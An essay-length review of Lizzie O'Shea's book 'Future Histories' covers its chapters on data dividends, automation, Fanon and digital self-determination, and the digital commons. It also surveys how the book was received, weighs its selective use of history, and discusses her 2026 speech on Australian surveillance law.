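Fifteen pounds was about two-thirds of a farm labourer's yearly earnings. In his introduction to the works of Thomas Paine, the historian Peter Linebaugh describes the pamphlet as a call for social reparations for class injustice.

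The same reasoning suits data fairly well. A company can take credit for its software but not for the behaviour of the millions of people who supply its data. One person's record is worth little until the company combines it with others, which is a reason to prefer a common fund to paying each user separately. But under Paine's plan, landlords would have kept their land. The radical Thomas Spence attacked him for this in the same year, calling the payments a poor substitute for common ownership by each parish. Spence's objection also applies to O'Shea's use of Paine, because she wants democratic control of technology and a dividend from Google would leave its managers in charge.

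The chapter's subtitle refers to Paine's other great cause, public participation. He thought the right to vote protected all other rights. O'Shea recently criticised Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s on similar grounds, complaining in an interview with York, of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, that politicians had failed to listen to young people, who cannot vote. She said early data suggested about seven in ten of those who'd had accounts were still using social media.

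### Less work and more living

In Chapter 8, O'Shea asks who shares in the proceeds of automation. According to Deane Barker's review, she advocates a universal basic income, which is a regular payment to everyone without conditions, and sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds. Alaska has combined something like the two since 1982 by paying residents a yearly dividend from a fund built with oil revenue.

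The book describes automation as it was understood in 2019, when much of the debate centred on a 2013 estimate that 47 per cent of American jobs were at risk. McGaughey, in *We need full employment and fair incomes, not unemployment and basic incomes*, replied that there was no credible evidence that technology would cause mass unemployment, and noted that Musk and Mark Zuckerberg supported a basic income. Their support should worry O'Shea's readers a little, since a basic income can keep people fed while the owners of the robots still make all the decisions. By 2026, according to IFOW's *AI, the Future of Work, and the Politics of the Welfare State*, people at all levels of education were anxious about AI, and this anxiety was strengthening support for a basic income or a robot tax.

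A basic income has two main rivals. Under universal basic services, the state provides necessities such as housing, transport and internet access for free. This protects people from landlords who would raise rents to absorb a cash payment, but gives them less choice than cash would. Under a job guarantee, the state offers paid work to anyone who wants it, which fits rather badly with O'Shea's promise of "less work and more living". Her chapter title is closer to the "post-work" thinking that Spencer (2026), in *Envisioning the Future of Work*, contrasts with mainstream economics.

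O'Shea's subtitle recommends downing tools, and workers have won shorter hours that way. Melbourne's stonemasons walked off their sites in April 1856 and got an eight-hour day without a pay cut. But they had bargaining power because the gold rush had made skilled labour scarce and their employers couldn't replace them. Automation threatens that power, so workers who want a share of the gains probably have to strike before their jobs are automated.

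### Fanon and digital self-determination

Chapter 9 has the most detailed proposals. O'Shea bases them on the ideas of Frantz Fanon, a psychiatrist from Martinique who joined Algeria's war of independence against France and died in 1961.

Fanon described how a black man in a white society met an identity that others had already made for him from "a thousand details, anecdotes, stories". Whatever he did, people read him through stereotypes, and he came to see himself through them too. In *Fanon and (digital) self-determination*, O'Shea (2019) compares this identity with the abstract one that companies assemble from people's data. The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt calls such profiles "digital doppelgangers", which follow people around the internet and steer them towards a future based on their past behaviour.

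Fanon thought people could throw off an imposed identity through struggle, and gave radio as an example. Before the war, Algerians saw it as the coloniser's instrument. Once the rebels had their own broadcasts, radio became a cheap way to reach a mostly illiterate population, and listening became a way to take part in the revolution. The French jammed the signal, so one man would press his ear to the set and pass on whatever he could make out. O'Shea wants people to take control of digital platforms in the same spirit.

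Algerian radio is a better argument for building open systems than for repurposing existing platforms. A radio that could play the French station could also play the rebel one, and neither broadcaster knew who was listening. Facebook's users, however, cannot use their accounts on a rival service, and Facebook records what they do.

O'Shea's name for her goal is digital self-determination, the power of people, singly and together, to shape their digital lives. She thinks secrecy and anonymity, which encryption can already provide, protect only "a thin slice" of the freedom people should have. They also need to be free from hidden manipulation. She proposes four measures:

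1. Companies and public bodies would have to disclose how they collect, store and use data. People could see the data behind their own profiles and change it.
2. The law would treat companies as "information fiduciaries", an idea of the law professor Jack Balkin. They would owe duties of care and loyalty to the people whose data they hold, as doctors and lawyers do.
3. Companies could not sell users' data to third parties, even if users had agreed to it in the terms of service.
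4. People would keep their data in decentralised systems. One of these, Solid, stores it in personal "pods", and each owner decides which applications may read what.

O'Shea thinks the ban on data sales could fundamentally weaken surveillance capitalism. That seems too hopeful, because Google and Facebook mostly sell advertisers access to people and keep the data. The ban would hurt data brokers much more. Her later proposal to ban microtargeting would do more damage to the business model. The fiduciary idea has a different weakness. As the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen pointed out in 2019, a company's directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, who profit when the company exploits its users.

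O'Shea would also decentralise medical records and verify them with a blockchain, a ledger copied across many computers so that nobody can easily tamper with it. This conflicts with her first measure, since patients cannot correct an entry in a ledger designed to be permanent. Engineers can avoid the conflict by keeping the record elsewhere and putting only its digital fingerprint in the ledger, but the fingerprint doesn't show whether the doctor's entry was true. O'Shea also treats the WannaCry attack of 2017, which hit nearly a quarter of a million computers, as a warning about centralised data. But WannaCry spread between individual machines through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. Many victims hadn't installed the update, and people looking after their own data at home might be even slower to install updates.

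By the time of her interview with York, O'Shea was concentrating on privacy law. She wanted Australians to have the right to delete their data and to sue over privacy harms, and she wanted to ban the commercial exploitation of children's information. She also liked the idea of a "digital duty of care" that would require platforms to disclose risks of harm and act on them.

Fanon's ideas apply imperfectly to internet users in general. O'Shea concedes in *Frantz Fanon Against Facebook* (2019) that their experience is "not comparable" to the violence of colonisation, but argues that Fanon deserves to be used outside his own time and place, as Marx and Freud are. This answers the charge of disrespect, but the comparison could still be inaccurate. Fanon suffered from judgments that people made on sight and that he could not help noticing, whereas a data profile is mostly invisible to the person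 it describes and often leads to nothing worse than an advertisement.

Some users do fare much worse than others. *Data and Afrofuturism* calls for closer attention to how turning human life into data builds on racism. Fanon's account fits Latanya Sweeney, who found the word "Arrested?" beside her own name, much better than it fits the average user.

The political situations also differ. Algerians under French rule faced rigged elections and an army, while many of O'Shea's readers can vote their governments out. O'Shea quotes Fanon's remark that nobody should expect colonialism "to commit suicide" and concludes that relying on the benevolence of state and capital would be a mistake. Yet her first three measures all need parliaments to pass them and courts to enforce them.

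### Old institutions and common cows

In chapter 10, O'Shea treats the digital world as an environment that needs care and looks to ancient forms of governance for ways to run modern infrastructure. The book begins with an Acknowledgment of Country, an Australian custom that recognises the Indigenous custodians of the land. The publisher's description of the audiobook links Indigenous struggles over land to the "digital climate".

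Indigenous data sovereignty is one way to put such ideas into practice. Native Nations Institute's *Keywords of the Datafied State* (2024) defines it as the right of Indigenous peoples to govern the collection, ownership and use of data about their communities and lands. It emphasises responsibilities to people and land over transactions. The term "self-determination" applies here in its ordinary sense, because these peoples have their own institutions.

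Bali's rice farmers offer a parallel in physical infrastructure. Since the eleventh century, they have shared irrigation water and co-ordinated their planting through associations called subaks. New America's *Lessons from the Past to Govern for the Future* (2023) credits the subaks with better harvests than a modern government could achieve. Farmers upstream control the water but have a reason to share it, because pests spread unless neighbouring fields lie fallow together. Users of a global network seldom need each other in this way, so the model would suit a town's broadband co-operative better than the whole internet.

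Chapter 11 defends the digital commons, meaning software, knowledge and networks held and governed in common. Its subtitle, "Socialize the Cows", makes sense as a reply to Garrett Hardin's essay "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968). Hardin imagined a shared pasture where each herder gains the full value of an extra cow but bears only part of the damage, so they all add cows and ruin the grass. The geographer David Harvey has pointed out that the problem would disappear if the herders owned the cattle in common too.

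Copying software doesn't use it up the way grazing uses up grass, so the greater risk is that everyone takes it and nobody maintains it. In 2014 researchers found a serious flaw, Heartbleed, in OpenSSL, free software that protected a large share of the world's websites. The project had one full-time worker and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Cloud companies, meanwhile, earn billions by running free software such as Linux on their own servers. In the pasture analogy, the code is the grass and these servers are the cows. Socialising the cows would mean putting at least some of the servers under public or common ownership.

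## How was the book received, and does its use of history hold up?

"Future Histories" was shortlisted for a major Australian prize, the non-fiction award in The Wheeler Centre's *2020 Victorian Premier’s Literary Awards* (2020). It was one of six books on the list and lost to Christina Thompson's *Sea People*, a history of how the Polynesians settled the Pacific. The judges called O'Shea's book "an intellectual kaleidoscope". They were probably receptive to it, since one of the five, Ali Alizadeh, had recently written a book about Marx and art, and another, Jacinda Woodhead, had edited the left-wing magazine *Overland*.

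Much of the press praise circulates as single sentences used in advertising. Penguin Random House, which distributes Verso's books in the United States, quotes one each from the *Times Literary Supplement*, the Australian literary magazine *Meanjin*, the library magazine *Choice* and *Engineering and Technology Magazine*. These excerpts reveal little about a reviewer's overall verdict. The one from *Engineering and Technology Magazine*, for instance, recommends the book to readers who want "a well-informed … perspective", with some of the original words omitted. Another line, about O'Shea's "engaging, sparkling prose", is attributed to New Books Network, but the same words appear in the publisher's synopsis on the bookseller Blackwell's website, so they don't count as a review.

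Verso also reprints a longer April 2019 review by Peter Whittaker of *New Internationalist*, a magazine about global justice, but doesn't name him. Whittaker valued the book for connecting technology to the history of progressive movements. He thought a book that only analyzed the digital present would have been "merely a useful addition" to a crowded field.

Goodreads users had given the book an average of about 3.8 stars out of five across 283 ratings, and two-thirds of them had given it four or five. People who choose a Verso book about the Paris Commune are not a random sample of readers, but their comments are often more searching than the press quotes.

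### Are the remedies thin?

Ruby Hamad, who reviewed the book for *Meanjin*, thinks it unfair to expect writers who expose a problem to solve it as well, but says O'Shea took on that task "with aplomb and considerable skill".

Readers on Goodreads disagree with Hamad and with each other. Kimee found more concrete calls to action than she had expected. Kelly finished the book without knowing what to do with the information. Victoria noticed a great many "musts", "shoulds" and "oughts", and couldn't tell whether O'Shea meant them for ordinary users or for technology policymakers. Another reader wanted more analysis and fewer solutions.

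These responses conflict less than they seem to, because the book offers plenty of ideas but little that readers could act on right away. O'Shea is often specific about the rules she wants and much less specific about who would bring them in. For example, she explains clearly how moderators would be elected, but less clearly what would make Facebook hold the election.

O'Shea's statement that she offers no prescriptive solutions is a fair defence against the complaint that her plans are incomplete, but a weaker one against Irene's objection that statements like "we must do thus-and-such" leave no room for other views. A writer who wants to start a conversation should give the best case against her own proposals. O'Shea does this when she defends opening up the software used in criminal trials, and doing so more often would have made her book more persuasive.

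The most serious criticism came from a sympathetic reader called Libertie, who admired the book's account of policing. Libertie pointed out that O'Shea distrusts governments throughout, yet asks government to socialise the internet and various corporations. O'Shea makes this request on the same page where she quotes the Indigenous educator Taiaiake Alfred, who rejects Western statecraft.

The problem is also practical. In O'Shea's history of the London docks, the state took over a private surveillance force and kept it going. A state that took over Google would acquire Google's records. O'Shea could reply that users might own such a company through a body independent of ministers, as some countries run their public broadcasters. But then most of the protection would come from laws keeping the police away from the records, and parliament could impose the same laws on a private company.

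### A book in episodes

Hettie O'Brien, in the *Times Literary Supplement*, described O'Shea's approach as "avowedly episodic" and said she mines history for "illuminating gems". T. P. Johnson, in *Choice*, found the perspective "polemical and eclectic", with "a pinch of socialism, a dash of anarchism", and welcomed the book's call to use technology for human ends. Both descriptions could be compliments or reservations.

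Readers were blunter. Devon found the jumps between historical and modern examples disorienting and thought each chapter was only a primer on its subject. Libertie sometimes couldn't see how a new topic connected to the page before. Irene complained that a page or two on a historical moment would be followed by twenty on how nobody had learned from it, and said she had learned more by looking the events up on Wikipedia.

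Jessica Dai enjoyed the book but already knew some of its technology examples, because books on technology and society tend to use the same ones. She guessed that someone trained in theory would find Freud and Fanon just as familiar. O'Shea wrote for two groups who each know half the material, so every reader is likely to find some of it too basic. Short episodes suit this mixed audience quite well, since nobody has to read a long account of what they already know.

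They can also prompt readers to do some history of their own. JC, another Goodreads reader, recognised the London dockers who topped up their wages with cargo. JC's grandfather was a longshoreman in colonial Singapore and brought home food such as potatoes from the port to eat or sell. JC's mother was so undernourished that school doctors prescribed her powdered milk, and JC doubts she would have survived childhood without the pilfered food. Brooks hoped a usable past would show people that others had faced the same obstacles, and JC's response is a good example.

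O'Shea's historical accounts are brief, so they leave out awkward facts. A two-page account of the Ford Pinto can include a shocking memo but has little room to explain what the memo was about. Her approach therefore works best for simple historical episodes and worst for those that historians or lawyers still dispute.

### Does it persuade anyone outside the left?

O'Shea is openly socialist. Herbert, in *Bibliophile*, a book column on the Perth LGBTQ news site OutInPerth, thought much of the book dealt with what O'Shea calls "capitalism's death drive". Herbert was sympathetic but not very hopeful. She said the idea of a society not driven by markets was not new, that Karl Marx had wanted something similar, and that the world was moving further away from it.

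Deane Barker gives the clearest response from outside the left on his personal blog. He calls the book "very much a call to socialism" and says he probably agrees with less than half of it, but he found every chapter interesting and thought O'Shea linked past and present well. Clare, a Goodreads reviewer, rejected some of the book's premises, including what she took to be its assumption that people are basically good, but found parts of it eye-opening. Another reader took off a star because O'Shea wrote favourably about Edward Snowden, who leaked secret documents about American surveillance.

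These readers liked the book more than they agreed with it, and none reports a change of mind. The technologists O'Shea wanted to reach don't always welcome theory, either. In *Favorite Books related to data ethics*, a discussion on the forum of fast.ai, which teaches people to build machine-learning systems, one contributor was sorry to have missed a talk by O'Shea but found that Verso's books could be "a little bogged down in Marxist theory". The contributor wanted separate editions for readers who already knew the theory and readers who didn't.

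O'Shea may have made readers harder to persuade than necessary, because several of her proposals don't depend on socialism. Anyone who thinks a manufacturer should answer for foreseeable harm can support crash tests for software. Alaska's yearly dividend, which resembles the schemes in her chapter on automation, began under a Republican governor, Jay Hammond. Readers could accept these measures and still reject public ownership of Google, but the book presents all these proposals as parts of one struggle against technology capitalism, which gives such readers less reason to consider the ones they could support.

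### History with an agenda

If O'Shea may tailor history to her agenda, anyone else may tailor it to theirs, which is the corruption that the historian H. W. Brands warned of. People have already used some of her heroes for very different causes. Ronald Reagan quoted Tom Paine when he accepted the Republican nomination in 1980. The US Department of Defense named a programming language after Ada Lovelace. Libertarians admire Jane Jacobs for her hostility to planners.

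Choosing examples selectively also hides counterexamples. Fanon's account of Algerian radio makes listening sound like a step towards freedom. But in Rwanda in 1994, Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines urged its listeners to kill their Tutsi neighbours, and many took part. Radio helped to mobilise people in both countries, so the Algerian example alone cannot show that mobilisation through a new medium is liberating.

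Counterexamples can come from the left as well. JC objected to the chapter on Jacobs, arguing that her dislike of modernist planning is compatible with gentrification and with condescension towards public housing, which socialist planners had worked to build. The objection has some merit. Jacobs's part of Greenwich Village kept its lively streets but became one of the most expensive places to live in New York. An internet modelled on it might similarly exclude people who couldn't afford to stay.

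O'Shea has a reply in her first chapter, where she presents a usable past as openly an argument about the future, based on choosing which traditions to value and which moments to remember. Emerson, the media scholar who borrowed O'Shea's term "future histories", quotes the passage with approval. On this view, the objection misunderstands what kind of book this is. A conservative who assembles a rival past is also arguing about what to value, and readers can judge between the two arguments.

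All historians select, and O'Shea tells readers what she is selecting for, which is a good answer to any charge of concealment. But her openness about her values doesn't settle questions of fact, such as whether Philip II commissioned the clockwork friar, what Ford's memo measured, and what Latanya Sweeney's study of advertisements found. In all three cases O'Shea gives the version that makes the powerful look worse or her lesson look neater. If the mistakes came from random carelessness, some would probably have worked against her argument.

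Her argument often still holds after the history is corrected. In the Pinto case, for example, Ford's crash tests were better evidence than the memo. How much her selective use of examples weakens the argument depends on what she wants each one to prove. Linux refutes the claim that only a company can produce complex software, even though O'Shea chose it because she likes the way people made it. The eight-hour day also refutes the claim that only better machines, not pressure from workers, can shorten working hours.

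But the title of her sixth chapter, "Collaborative Work Is Liberating and Effective", is a general claim, so the choice of examples matters a great deal. Volunteers abandon many of the open-source projects they start, and a reader who hears only about Linux cannot tell how often collaboration works or what it needs to succeed. The same problem applies to the step from "Parisians governed themselves in 1871" to "users should govern Facebook". The Paris example makes government by users easier to imagine, but it provides very little evidence of how likely it is to work.

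The political scientist Elinor Ostrom provided an example of stronger evidence in *Governing the Commons* (1990). She examined shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems, including some that had lasted for centuries and others that had failed or stayed fragile. By comparing them, she found that in the durable ones members helped make the rules, monitors answered to the members, and penalties started small. Ostrom's history is as usable as O'Shea's, and it is harder to make fit any argument because it includes failures. It also supports one of O'Shea's better ideas, since moderators whom users can vote out answer to the people they monitor.

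### Old machines

Emerson works in media archaeology, which studies old and abandoned technologies to understand present ones. In her 2021 chapter for a handbook on the digital humanities, she hopes O'Shea's idea can connect media archaeology with digital projects about social injustice. O'Shea mostly looks to people and movements for alternatives, while Emerson looks to machines and networks. She draws six values from them: slow, small, open, cooperative, care and failure.

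Her best example of cooperation is Community Memory, which five people set up in Berkeley, California, in the early 1970s. They connected a handful of scavenged teletype terminals to a donated computer and put them in places such as record shops, libraries and co-operative supermarkets. Anyone could read messages for free, and posting one cost 25 cents or more. The network closed in 1975. Emerson concedes that it may not be a relevant model for funding a network today, and says that other small early networks did not always achieve the community they made possible. She mostly uses history to broaden what people can imagine, and choosing examples selectively harms that use of history least.

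Her sixth value is more problematic. The Altair computer in her laboratory malfunctions almost every week, which she sees as a reason to be open to the rewards of failure. If an old machine can illustrate durability when it works and the value of failure when it doesn't, nothing it does could count against her argument.

### The docks in 2026

O'Shea returned to the book in October 2026, in a speech to the New South Wales Council for Civil Liberties and an essay based on the speech. In the essay, she says she had wanted to treat technology as "a human creation with a human history" and not as something divine or ghostly that descends on society. She begins with Paine, who wrote that people who expect the blessings of freedom must "undergo the fatigues of supporting it". She then retells the story of the Thames police and applies it to Australian surveillance law.

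By her count, Australia has passed more than 100 security bills in two decades, at one point one every six weeks. Parliament had an average of five days to consider each. Some of the most controversial laws used data and systems that companies already had. One requires telecommunications companies to keep records of customers' communications, and another, the Assistance and Access Act of 2018, aims to weaken encryption. In July 2026 the official who monitors national security law raised concerns about overreach. A month later the government proposed making permanent several controversial powers of ASIO, the domestic intelligence agency.

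O'Shea sees the same alliance of business and state that policed the docks, and describes technology companies as "overwhelmingly compliant". The resemblance is only partial, because London's merchants wanted the Marine Police Office and paid for it, whereas Apple and other technology companies lobbied against the encryption law before it passed. They had a commercial reason to object, since customers buy phones partly for their security. Campaigners therefore have a possible ally that the dockers never had. O'Shea also writes that the *New York Times* called Australia the "world's most secretive democracy", but the newspaper's 2019 headline said only that it "may well be".

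In the same speech, according to Nellist's (2026) report *Lizzie O'Shea* for the socialist newspaper *Green Left*, O'Shea accused the Labor government of having "effectively abandoned" the regulation of AI and facial recognition. She said that fewer than one in ten Australians think it reasonable for a shop to ask for biometric information, such as a face scan. She also cited a University of Melbourne study in which 87 per cent said they would be more inclined to trust and use AI products if international standards protected them. These figures are evidence of public support for regulation, but not for the much larger step of democratic control over the companies.

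O'Shea saw signs that the public will resist in recent local disputes, such as a campaign to get the American data company Palantir out of the Coles supermarket chain and the defeat of a proposed data centre in Lane Cove, a suburb of Sydney. In 2019 she had wanted to bring together technologists, activists, makers and critical thinkers, and in 2026 she called on "organisers, agitators, lawyers, ratbags and policy nerds".
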